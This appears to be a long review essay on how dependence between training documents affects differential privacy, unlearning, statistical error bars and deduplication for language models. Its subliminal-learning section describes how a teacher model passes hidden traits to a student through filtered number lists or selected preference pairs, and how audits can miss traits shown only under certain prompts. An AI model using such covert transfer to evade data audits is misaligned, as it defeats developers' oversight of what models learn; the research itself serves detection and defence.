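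Changing D₁ from 0 to 1 while D₂ stays fixed moves the sum by 1, so the density at any published figure changes by a factor of at most exp(ε). But an observer who knows how the records are related will expect D₂ to be higher when D₁ is 1. To this observer, the sum is 0.5X if D₁ is 0 and 1.5 + 0.5X if D₁ is 1. These differ by 1.5 for every value of X, so the bound becomes exp(1.5ε), and averaging over X leaves it unchanged. At ε = 1, the maximum factor rises from 2.7 to 4.5. An observer who initially thought 0 and 1 equally likely could then become 82% sure of D₁'s value, rather than 73%.

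The larger factor doesn't apply to a strong adversary, who already knows D₂. Liu and colleagues describe their attacker as knowing every other record, but their calculation averages over D₂.

Their remedy, dependent differential privacy, redefines which datasets are neighbours. Maughan and Near (2022) explain in *Improving Utility for Privacy-Preserving Analysis of Correlated Columns using Pufferfish Privacy* that two datasets are dependent neighbours if changing one record also changes up to L − 1 others through their known relationship, and that the usual inequality must hold for all such pairs. To achieve this, the mechanism adds noise in proportion to a weighted sum, in which the changed record has weight 1 and each related record has a weight between 0 and 1. In the two-record example, the weights add up to 1.5. Jiang, Pei and colleagues (2021), in *Applications of Differential Privacy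 in Social Network Analysis*, compare this with the cruder method of treating related records as completely dependent, which would give 2 and so require a third more noise. According to *Dependent differential privacy for correlated data*, ordinary differential privacy with a stricter ε also gives this protection, so a developer doesn't necessarily need a new mechanism. The developer does need to know the correlation, because it determines how much stricter ε must be. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Correlated Data in Differential Privacy*, warn that the weights can come out too high or too low when the correlation is only partly known.

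When records are perfectly correlated, the strength of the correlation doesn't need to be estimated. In *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, Arpita Ghosh and Robert Kleinberg imagine a woman named Athena and her identical twin Adina, whose records always match. Changing both records from 0 to 1 takes two steps, through a dataset in which the twins differ. Differential privacy covers that dataset even though it can never occur, so each step changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, and the twins' protection weakens from ε to 2ε. If all n people in the database are clones of Athena, it weakens to nε.

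The same argument works for any k documents, with no assumption about where they came from. Start with the full dataset D₀ and remove the documents one at a time, which gives D₁, D₂ and so on up to D_k. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so

P(M(D₀) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · P(M(D_k) ∈ S).

A differential privacy guarantee weakens as it covers more documents, a property researchers call group privacy. At ε = 0.5, removing one document changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.65, while removing ten copies together can change it by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148. At a 5% false-positive rate, a test for whether the text was in the training data can detect it at most 8.2% of the time if it appeared once. If it appeared ten times, the bound exceeds 100% and so doesn't limit the test. Defenders of the record-level view accept this theorem, so the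 disagreement is about whether a developer should quote the bound for one document or for the whole cluster.

A developer can also use the theorem in reverse, training with ε/k per record to get a guarantee of ε for any group of k records. Song, Wang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data*, state the general form, group differential privacy. The developer lists the groups, and the ordinary inequality must hold whenever two datasets differ only within one group. Song and colleagues also show that this can require a lot of noise. In one of their examples, a researcher measures one person's physical activity at T moments and wants to publish how often the person walked, ran or sat. All the measurements are related, so they form one group, and the noise in each published count has to be about T/ε. One of their datasets has around 10,000 observations per person,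 so at ε = 1 the noise would be about as large as the total count.

Pufferfish can do better here because measurements far apart in time are almost unrelated. If activity follows a Markov chain, in which the next activity depends only on the current one, Song and colleagues need noise proportional only to the time the chain takes to become nearly independent of its starting point. This reduction in noise depends on the chosen set of distributions. An observer's beliefs may lie outside that set but, given each secret, assign probabilities within a factor of e^Δ of those of some distribution in it. In that case, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + 2Δ. Unlike in differential privacy, the ε values for several releases from the same data also do not always add up to a valid Pufferfish guarantee for the releases together.

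### The unit of protection in language models

Developers usually train differentially private language models with a modified form of gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch, shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise to the average. The resulting privacy guarantee applies to whatever the developer counts as one example.

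Google used this method throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model it released in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports a guarantee with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where δ is a small allowance added to the right-hand side of the inequality. The unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. One sequence can contain several short documents, and a long document can span many sequences. The team sampled documents from better sources more often, in some cases up to seven times, but sampled those from most sources fewer than three times. If a sequence occurs twice as a result, it counts as two separate units under the guarantee.

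Group privacy shows roughly what a per-unit differential privacy guarantee means for a whole document. If the guarantee for one unit has a factor of e^ε and an additive allowance of δ, the guarantee for k units has a factor of e^(kε) and an allowance of δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

| Sequences removed together | Factor | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 55 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 0.00002 |
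| 12 | 26 billion | 0.46 |
| 13 | 196 billion | above 1 |

A short page sampled seven times can appear in seven sequences, and the resulting factor of 1.2 million is hardly a limit. From 13 sequences on, the allowance exceeds 1, so the inequality holds for any training procedure. A single document of more than 12,288 tokens, or roughly 9,000 words, reaches that point without any copies.

These figures come from the general theorem, and the true protection is probably better. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, note that researchers have proved tighter group bounds for this training algorithm. The VaultGemma team also tested their model for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation,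 even approximate, although every earlier Gemma model showed some. But this test detects copied wording, so a model could pass it while repeating the same facts in other words.

Even sequence-level protection reduces a model's performance. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on a trivia test, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size, and its developers estimate that it is about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, add that the noise makes training less stable.

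User-level differential privacy defines neighbouring datasets as those that differ by everything one person contributed. Chua and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 small on 240,173 emails from the energy company Enron. The median sender had two emails in the dataset and the most prolific had 5,049. Under record-level privacy with ε = 0.5, the general theorem gives the median sender a guarantee of ε = 1 and the most prolific sender one of about 2,500, which is too large to provide any protection.

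There are two main ways to give every user the same guarantee. A developer can keep at most k records per user and apply group privacy, or can change the training algorithm so that it samples users, averages the gradients of each user's records, and shrinks the average before adding noise. Chua and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With at most ten emails per sender and no privacy guarantee, perplexity was 19.5. User-level privacy through the group method raised it to 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. On summaries of books, the rise was much smaller, from 25.6 to 27.3 at ε = 1. These increases include the effect of adding any privacy guarantee, so they overstate the effect of protecting whole users instead of single records. However, they already reflect the tighter group bounds. Google Research's *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential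 privacy* reports that earlier work on the capping method added orders of magnitude more noise than its guarantee required.

User-level privacy methods can also rely on an assumption of independence. Chua and colleagues tried a user-level algorithm whose theoretical accuracy is the best known if all records are i.i.d. The algorithm checks whether the users' average gradients are close together and, if they are not, stops without a useful result. Chua and colleagues concluded that the i.i.d. assumption may be too restrictive for real data.

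### Error bars for clustered data

Statisticians have long had tools that take the cluster as the unit, and these apply to audits, test scores and averages of influence scores. The design effect needs a value for the intraclass correlation and, in its simple form, clusters of equal size. Cluster-robust variance needs neither. For the average x̄ of n documents, it is

V = (1/n²) · Σ_g (Σ_{i in g} (xᵢ − x̄))²,

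where g runs over the clusters. Within each cluster the auditor adds up the deviations from the average before squaring, so documents that err in the same direction reinforce one another.

Suppose an auditor finds that 20% of 1,000 documents are harmful, and the documents form 100 clusters of ten exact copies. The deviations from the mean add up to 8 in each of the 20 harmful clusters and to −2 in each of the other 80. The squares of these sums total 1,600, so V is 0.0016 and the standard error is 4 percentage points, the same as for 100 independent documents. The usual formula, which treats all 1,000 documents as independent, would give 1.3 points.

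The same idea works for a regression, for example of documents' influence scores on their length and source:

V = (XᵀX)⁻¹ · (Σ_g X_gᵀ u_g u_gᵀ X_g) · (XᵀX)⁻¹,

where X holds the explanatory variables, X_g holds the rows for cluster g, and u_g holds that cluster's prediction errors. Both formulas allow any pattern of dependence inside a cluster, but they require the clusters to be independent of one another. They also need many clusters, none of which dominates the total. With only a few dozen, the estimate tends to be too small, and a single sentence with 60,000 copies could easily violate the condition on dominance.

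When a statistic, such as a median, has no convenient formula for its standard error, an auditor can use the cluster bootstrap. The auditor draws clusters at random with replacement, keeps every document in each cluster drawn, and recomputes the statistic. The spread of the results over about a thousand repetitions estimates the standard error. Resampling single documents would break up the clusters and make the error bars too narrow. The bootstrap has the same requirements as the formulas. It works better for statistics computed on a finished model than for training itself, because each repetition of training would need a new run, on data that contains only about 63% of the clusters and repeats many of them. Repeated text can affect what a model memorises, so the resampled corpus might also teach the model something different from the original.

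Leaving out one cluster at a time avoids adding repetitions. If an evaluator holds out whole clusters for testing, no test document has a relative from its own cluster in the training set. Retraining without a cluster also directly measures that cluster's group effect. This takes one training run per cluster, so it is practical only for small models or a short list of suspect clusters.

### Learning from dependent data

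One question in learning theory is how far a model's average loss on its training data can be from its expected loss on new data. For one fixed model, n independent documents and losses between 0 and 1, the chance of a gap larger than t is at most 2exp(−2nt²), by Hoeffding's inequality. For a trained model, theorists add a penalty for how many different models the training could have produced. Versions for dependent data mostly replace n with a smaller number, and their assumptions about the dependence differ.

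Blocking is for ordered data in which dependence fades with distance, a property called mixing. It cuts the sequence into blocks of length a, discards every other block, and treats the rest as independent. Treating them as independent adds a term to the failure probability that grows with the number of blocks and with the dependence that remains across a gap of length a. With 10,000 documents and blocks of 20, the effective sample size is 250. Blocking suits a diary or a news feed better than a web corpus, where a copy can appear anywhere. Shuffling the corpus doesn't help, because any two positions are then equally likely to hold copies, so dependence never fades with distance.

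A dependency graph does not require the documents to be in any order. It has a line between any two documents that might be related, so that sets of documents with no lines between them are independent. Each document then gets a colour, with no line joining two of the same colour, so documents of one colour are independent of each other. If χ colours are enough, the bound for n documents and a gap of t becomes 2exp(−2nt²/χ). Separate clusters of 20 need 20 colours, so 10,000 documents count as 500, and the bound for a gap of 0.05 rises from less than 10⁻²¹ to about 16%. The method's weakness is that a line has the same effect on the bound whether it joins exact copies or pages with a faint resemblance.

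Dobrushin's condition, which comes from mathematical physics, covers the opposite case, in which all the documents are related but only weakly. The influence of document j on document i is the most that changing j can alter the probability of any event about i while all other documents stay fixed. The condition requires the influences on each document to add up to less than 1. Averages then behave nearly as they would for independent data, though the guarantee weakens as the total approaches 1. A single exact copy violates the condition, because each copy completely determines the other and so has an influence of 1 on it. A developer would therefore have to merge copies into clusters before applying the condition to the weaker links between clusters.

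Ghosh and Kleinberg prove a similar result for privacy. They measure influence by ratios of probabilities. If the influences on each person total at most 1 − η, then ε-differential privacy limits the change in anyone's odds to a factor of e^(2ε/η). At ε = 0.5 and η = 0.5, the factor is e², or about 7.4. As the total approaches 1, the loss of privacy can grow without limit, and a small increase in correlation can then greatly increase that loss.

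### Objections to clusters

Most of these tools assume that each document belongs to one cluster, but a document such as a wire report belongs to several. For error bars, an auditor can partly correct for this by computing the cluster-robust variance by author and by topic, adding the two, and subtracting the variance computed for groups that share both. Dependency graphs also allow overlap, as do the groups in Song and colleagues' definition. But relationships form chains. If a page resembles a second page and the second shares an author with a third, a cautious developer might group all three, and continuing this way could join most of the web into one cluster. The guarantee for that cluster would face the no-free-lunch problem again.

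Grouping documents by author also does not group them by topic. When a reply quotes an email, the same words appear under a second sender, and sender-level privacy covers the two emails separately. The natural response is to choose the unit that fits the claim. The author is a suitable unit for a promise to a writer or a limit on what one malicious contributor can do, while a cluster of semantic duplicates is better suited to removing a fact. But differential privacy with topics as units would defeat the purpose of training. If everything written about chemistry is one unit and ε is small, the model has to be almost the same as one trained without any chemistry. For topics, the cluster-level view is more plausible as a way to decide what to remove and measure than as a privacy guarantee for the whole corpus.

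Someone has to decide where each cluster ends, and careful people may disagree. If a developer uses a model to judge similarity, the boundaries will also depend on that model. Maughan and Near warn of unexpected privacy failures when the modelled correlations don't match the real ones. Supporters of clusters can reply that some choice is inevitable, given the no-free-lunch argument, and that an explicit choice is easier to criticise. Making a cluster too large is also safer than making it too small. A group guarantee covers any change within the group, so an oversized cluster reduces accuracy but still protects the documents that belong together, whereas an undersized one leaves some related documents outside the guarantee.

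That drawback is the main practical objection, and it seems weakest for copies. The Enron results without differential privacy suggest that extra records from the same source soon add little. Perplexity fell from 23.0 to 19.9 when Chua and colleagues raised the cap from two emails per sender to five, but only to 19.5 at ten. With differential privacy at ε = 1, a cap of five gave better results than a cap of ten, because the larger cap required more noise. Near-duplicates should add even less than different emails by the same person, so a developer could probably discard most of them with little loss. Groups of documents with different content are harder to reduce, since each document left out may contain something the others don't.

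Maughan and Near, like McSherry, question whether inferences from correlated records violate privacy. In their example, a chess club meets on Thursday afternoons, so a statistic about where most members were also suggests where any one member was. This doubt matters less for dangerous text, because a remaining copy is a hazard no matter who wrote it.

The evidence on using authors as units is thin and comes from small, tidy datasets. Chua and colleagues used Enron emails, which have named senders, and book summaries, which have no author names. For the summaries, which had only 9,600 training records, they had to use the book as the unit instead. Koh and colleagues' crowdworkers wrote short sentence pairs on request. VaultGemma was trained on web-scale data, but its guarantee does not take authorship into account. These studies do not show how strongly one web author's pages depend on one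 another, how much an author-level guarantee would reduce accuracy in pretraining, or how often a developer could identify the author.

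## The view that no grouping of documents is enough

Grouping documents helps a developer only if the documents that teach a model something share a visible link, such as wording, meaning or an author. Supporters of the behaviour-level view argue that models also learn from documents with no such link.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals that researchers call unlearning. Removal rids a model of chosen training data and its effect on the parameters. Suppression makes certain content less likely to appear in the outputs, through further training or a filter that screens answers before users see them.

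The two goals suit different kinds of information. Observed information is what the developer feeds to the model in training, such as a sentence containing Susan's phone number. Latent information is in none of the training data, but people can extract it from the trained model because of patterns the model has learned. Suppose one document says that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model trained on both may be able to answer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. Bogen and colleagues use the term "higher-order concepts" for more complex combinations, such as an artistic style or a skill, though they admit the boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

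A developer can search a dataset for observed information and delete it. Latent information has no location in the dataset, so the developer has to guess which documents the model would derive it from, and can easily remove too little or too much. For example, someone could work out the formulas of toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course, but few developers would want a model without any knowledge of chemistry. Removing documents therefore doesn't guarantee that the model won't output the information. Suppressing those outputs may leave the information in the parameters, and it may resurface. A filter may even have to learn the information it blocks, such as what Spiderman looks like.

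### Secrets without boundaries

Personal information is hard to separate into records for a similar reason. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, give the example of Alice, who texts Bob about her divorce. Bob asks her about custody and later mentions the divorce to Charlie. If a developer deletes Alice's messages, Bob's replies still reveal the divorce. If the developer deletes their whole conversation, Bob's conversation with Charlie still reveals it, though Alice never took part in that one. User-level differential privacy has the same gap, since it covers what Alice wrote but not what others wrote about her.

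A larger unit doesn't solve the problem, because it is unclear where the secret ends. A later message that calls Alice "single" might count as part of it. The number of people who share a secret has no natural limit either. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for over a year before publishing. Their emails may not have resembled one another, so deduplication might not have stopped a model trained on them from learning about the investigation. Group privacy would give little protection to a secret that so many people share.

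Brown and colleagues accept differential privacy's formal guarantee but doubt that it gives people the privacy they expect. They would prefer a guarantee for each secret, but a developer would need to know the boundaries of every secret to provide one.

### Facts that no document states

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can infer a fact from evidence scattered across its training documents. They gave five well-known cities, including Paris, code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 examples of distances and directions between the coded cities and known ones, with about 5,000 examples per coded city. A single distance only places a city on a circle. They also left out known cities within 2,000 kilometres of a coded city, so that no nearby city would reveal its location.

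When asked what the code name stood for, ten fine-tuned models named the correct city 56% of the time on average. They also assigned an average probability of 57% to the correct local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries. None of the training examples named the coded city or mentioned food. The prompts contained no examples, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning first.

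Another task resembles the bag of coins that illustrates de Finetti's theorem. The researchers trained models on the results of individual coin tosses, from which the models had to learn the coin's hidden chance of heads. Someone who thinks chances of 0.7 and 0.8 are equally likely should be 53% sure of 0.8 after seeing one head. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell the two apart with 90% confidence. Yet the probability each fine-tuned model gave to 0.8 was enough to identify the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Deleting any one toss from the training data would have made almost no difference to these results.

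The ability was unreliable, especially for complicated patterns, and the training data was narrow and designed for the purpose. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to do this with dangerous knowledge. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so that judgement may not apply to later models.

The experiment is also weaker evidence against clusters than it first appears. A filter that checks each document for the name "Paris" would let every example through, but a search for "City 50337" would find them all. In a harder task, the researchers removed the names and trained models on the outputs of two unnamed mathematical functions. The models did better than chance at identifying the functions, but their accuracy was poor, and the examples still shared a format. Documents on the open web that give evidence for a dangerous fact might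 share neither a name nor a format, and these experiments did not test that case.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model learns a trait from training data that seems unrelated to that trait. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) explain and repeat the procedure in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The experimenter gives a teacher model a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You love owls." The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and the experimenter discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers. A student model, which starts as a copy of the same base model, trains on the remaining answers without seeing the system prompt. Afterwards, it often names the teacher's favourite animal as its own.

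The result depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. When training could change all of the student's parameters, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. It did so 87% of the time when they restricted training to a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that can change each parameter matrix in only one direction.

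With 500,000 different sequences, Feng and colleagues also found strong transfer when they trained all the parameters instead of an adapter. Repeating a small dataset many times worked much less well than using more sequences. The full-parameter result counts against the conclusion of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) that the effect was a quirk of such adapters, which are usually trained with LoRA.

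Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why a shared base model should matter. In a simple version, the base model has parameters θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that produces the trait. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with the parameters. The two models' outputs differ by about JΔ, so with squared error and step size η the student's parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

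Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

To a first approximation, the student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. It can move away if it starts from different parameters. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theory covers a single training step and doesn't guarantee the same alignment throughout training.

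Later experiments suggest that a shared base model helps a great deal but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small models and counted how often a student favoured the target animal more than any control student did. With the same 160-million-parameter base model, this happened in 97% of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting parameters and a different order of pretraining data, it happened in 19% of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 0.8 points.

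In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found that the original method produced meaningful transfer in only one of the four models they tested, and none for a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans. However, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in seven new tasks, so it isn't confined to lists of numbers.

The signal that carries the trait seems to be partly a property of the whole collection. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. These sequences kept 40–92% of the transfer in three small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in another family, OLMo. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. Where frequencies carry the trait, reading the documents one at a time is unlikely to reveal it.

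Supporters of clusters can fairly reply that all of these sequences have the same author, so a developer who knew which model wrote them could remove them together. But Feng and colleagues also studied a method in which the teacher writes none of the training data. The experimenter takes an existing dataset of preferred and rejected answers and keeps the pairs that the teacher's system prompt makes it favour most strongly. A student trained on this selection can acquire the teacher's preference, even though the selected answers may have many authors. The documents are linked by how someone chose them, which comparisons of content or authorship are not designed to find.

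### Whether behaviour traces to a few documents

Data attribution is most useful when a few documents explain a behaviour. In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) use the term "data attribution hypothesis" for the belief that specific behaviours come from specific training examples. They point out that this belief usually includes an unstated assumption that those examples are a small part of the corpus.

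To study behaviour without this assumption, they measured how densely the training data surrounds a test question, using a model that places texts with similar meanings close together. When they added paraphrases of 1,000 test questions to the data for fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model, accuracy on those questions rose, and the density measure predicted the improvement. Results for ordinary pretraining data were less clear. Text with closer neighbours in the corpus was slightly easier for a model to predict, but the relationship reversed when they estimated density from a random sample of the corpus. Similarity therefore explains something about what models learn, but this measure of it is far from complete.

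The assumption probably holds for some behaviours and not others. In *Concept Influence*, small subsets of the data drove much of the emergent misalignment, so attribution was useful. In the coin task, the knowledge is spread over many tosses that each contribute very little. Subliminal learning may fall in between. Nief and colleagues describe work by Schrodi and colleagues in which hiding a limited set of tokens from training eliminated the effect. The hidden tokens were those where the teacher and student would have predicted different numbers. The signal can therefore be concentrated in certain tokens even when those tokens are scattered over many documents.

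An attribution method will always rank some documents highest, even if the behaviour comes from the whole collection. A developer can check the ranking by retraining without the top-ranked documents. If the behaviour barely changes, either the scores are poor or many more documents are responsible.

### Testing the model instead

Supporters of the behaviour-level view conclude that claims about a model's behaviour should rest on tests of the model. A test can detect dangerous knowledge whether the model copied it from one page or pieced it together from thousands. The subliminal learning results also support testing, because the same numbers produced a preference for cats in 3% or 87% of answers depending on the training method. Inspecting the data alone could not have shown how the student would behave. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend that people who audit synthetic data consider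 how developers will train on it.

But tests can miss behaviour too. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With that prompt, 97.9% of the student's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. Without a system prompt, only 13.0% did, close to the 8.9% they measured before training. An auditor who tested only without the prompt could easily have concluded that the training had no effect. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen", the name of the model, when asked for a favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions. They recommend testing with both kinds of question.

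Tests for dangerous knowledge have similar gaps. Bogen and colleagues note that multiple-choice tests don't measure what a model can do when a user supplies missing information in the prompt. They also cite research in which further training on harmless, unrelated text restored abilities that unlearning had suppressed. On privacy, Brown and colleagues warn that methods for extracting training data keep improving, so a model that withstands today's attacks may not withstand later ones. They recommend training only on text that people intended for fully public use.

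The prompts in a test can also depend on one another. Nief and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 50 prompts. The 5,000 answers are a large sample for a claim about those 50 prompts, but for a claim about questions in general, each prompt is a cluster of 100 answers. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 50.5 and the effective sample size is about 99.

The difference is especially important when a test finds no failures. If an auditor sees none in 5,000 independent answers, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.06%. But if the answers came from 50 prompts, and the model always fails or always succeeds on a given prompt, the auditor has tested only 50 cases and the limit is about 6%. Even the 6% limit assumes that the auditor drew the prompts at random from the questions users might ask. Fifty rewordings of "What is your favourite animal?" are semantic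 duplicates, and they would reveal little about what the model does when someone asks it for a story.

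## Does deduplication make web data independent?

Developers remove duplicates from web text before they train on it, a step called deduplication. This removes an enormous amount of copying but not all dependence between documents, because software can only remove the kinds of repetition it measures, and most deduplication software measures shared wording. If deduplication removed all dependence, every cluster would contain a single document, a guarantee about a record would also cover its content, and the cluster-level view would be unnecessary.

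### Matching words

The simplest method is exact hashing. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from each document's full text, and the developer keeps one document per hash. This is fast, but changing a single date produces a different hash, so near-identical copies are kept.

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) used two methods that find more repeated text. One, exact substring matching, finds passages that recur in otherwise different documents. Software joins the whole dataset into one long string and alphabetically sorts all its suffixes, which are the stretches of text from any position to the end. For "banana", the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Suffixes that begin with the same passage are next to each other in the list, so one pass through it finds every repeat. When two documents shared at least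 50 tokens in a row, the team deleted the passage from one of them.

MinHash, the second method, compares whole documents. It represents each document as the set of its n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The similarity of two documents is the Jaccard index J, the number of n-grams they share divided by the number that appear in either. Nobody can compare every pair among billions of documents, so software applies random hash functions to the n-grams and keeps only the smallest values. Two documents have the same smallest value with probability J. The software then sorts these values into r groups of b and flags a pair of documents if they agree on every value in at least one group. The probability of flagging a pair is

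1 − (1 − J^b)^r.

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues ran MinHash on 5-grams with r = 450 buckets of b = 20 hashes each, which flags 99.5% of document pairs with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 but only 30% of pairs at 0.7. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web corpus, used 14 buckets of 8 hashes, which flags 92% of pairs at 0.8 and 56% at 0.7. Two developers who both report MinHash deduplication may therefore have removed different documents.

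In 2021, these methods found extensive repetition that earlier cleaning had missed. C4, a corpus of 360 million web documents, had already been filtered for duplicates, but one 61-word sentence about wedding designs still occurred 61,036 times in its training data and 61 times in its validation data, the part held back for testing. MinHash identified 3.04% of C4's training documents as near-duplicates, compared with 13.63% in a corpus of news articles, where several sites had often published the same story. The largest cluster of near-duplicates in C4 contained 250,933 documents. About 4.6% of C4's validation documents had a near-duplicate in the training data, so scores on them partly measured memory of the training text.

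A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the original C4 copied more than 1% of its unprompted output from the training data. Training on a deduplicated version reduced this about tenfold without making the model worse at predicting new text.

### What developers do now

Raw web crawls contain far more copies than C4 did. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that exact hashing reduced 245 billion web pages to 97 billion documents when the company prepared data for Beam, an open-weights model with 501 billion parameters. Leaving aside non-English pages, MinHash followed by an edit-distance check then removed 52.6% of the remaining tokens. In *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), exact hashing reduced 184.9 billion documents from twelve years of crawls to 41.4 billion.

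Deduplication also misses copies that the developer never compares. FineWeb, a widely used English corpus, was deduplicated one crawl at a time, and *ManufactuBERT* (2025) reports that many duplicates remain as a result. *K2-V2* (2025) instead compared documents across 99 crawls. *FineWeb2* compared all documents within a language but not across languages, so a page and its translation can both stay. *FineWeb2* and *K2-V2* also compare only whole documents, so repeated templates, copyright notices and quoted passages remain in pages that otherwise differ. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) targets these passages, and notes that when developers split a corpus to save computation, the result depends on which copies land in the same part.

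After removing duplicates, developers often repeat documents on purpose. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones, so it processed each unique token 1.73 times on average. FineWeb2 records how many documents were in each cluster of duplicates so that developers can sample frequently copied pages more often. These repeats are fairly harmless for data interventions because the developer knows about them, whereas duplicates that the software failed to match cause trouble. Reflection records which source document every stretch of training text came from, so deleting a source could also delete all its deliberate repeats.

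Developers check training data for overlap with tests in a similar way. Reflection drops a training document if it contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-grams in any test item. But a paraphrased test question could easily pass this check, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that training on paraphrases of test questions raises scores.

### Copies with small changes

A few edits can hide a copy from both of the 2021 methods. Suppose someone changes ten evenly spaced words in a 100-word text. Each change alters five of the 96 5-grams, so the two versions share 46 of 146 distinct 5-grams, and J is 0.32. FineWeb2's settings would flag such a pair about 0.1% of the time. The longest unchanged run is nine words, which is too short for a 50-token match.

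Text like this is common. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) sampled 2,000 sequences of 100 tokens from The Pile, a large public training corpus. Each sequence occurred between 32 and 1,024 times. The study then searched for fuzzy duplicates, which are sequences of the same length with a few tokens replaced. Almost 30% of the sequences had at least one fuzzy duplicate that differed in four tokens or fewer. For 10% of them, the fuzzy duplicates outnumbered the exact copies. These figures are, if anything, too low, because the search covered only sequences that occurred at least twice.

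Models memorise text from fuzzy duplicates almost as well as from exact ones. The same team planted sequences in books, fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books, and tested how well they could tell planted sequences from new ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A single copy gave a score of 0.59 and ten identical copies gave 0.90. When each repeat differed from the original in four random tokens, the score was still 0.87. Spreading the four changes evenly gave 0.86, and the longest passage any two copies shared then averaged 41 tokens, so a 50-token filter would usually have missed them.

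*The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026) compares how much fuzzy duplicates and exact copies add to memorisation. Across four small models, a duplicate with 10% of its tokens replaced added 0.60 to 0.65 times as much as an exact copy. A duplicate with half its tokens replaced still added 0.13 to 0.19 times as much.

They then searched SlimPajama, a corpus whose creators had removed 49.6% of the original data as duplicate documents. They picked 100 sequences that each still occurred about 1,000 times. From 5% of the corpus, they estimated that each sequence had roughly 4,000 further versions within 14 edits. Even if each version had only 0.6 times the effect of an exact copy, together they would have the effect of 2,400 exact copies, assuming the effects add up. Deleting repeated 50-token passages would still leave about 2,500 versions per sequence within 20 edits. Most sequences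 are repeated much less than these, but over 700,000 sequences in SlimPajama occur at least 1,000 times. One source of fuzzy duplicates was a set of Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow a template and differ mainly in the name and a few facts.

### Matching meanings

To find paraphrases, developers use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *ManufactuBERT* describes a common procedure called SemDeDup, which embeds every document, sorts the results into groups (1,000 in this case), and removes documents that are too close to another in the same group. It can miss duplicates that fall into different groups because it compares documents only within a group. It can also miss passages shared between long documents. *ManufactuBERT* splits long documents into chunks of 512 tokens and averages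 the chunks' embeddings, so one shared passage may have little effect on the average.

After running MinHash on CuraWeb, Li, Zhou and colleagues used embeddings to look for what it had missed. They found new crawls of old pages and families of templated pages, such as tax-rate calculators for different places. Some families contained hundreds of thousands of documents, and the software classed up to 99.96% of a family as redundant. Whether that is right depends on the purpose, because the calculator pages have nearly the same structure but the tax rate in each place is a separate fact.

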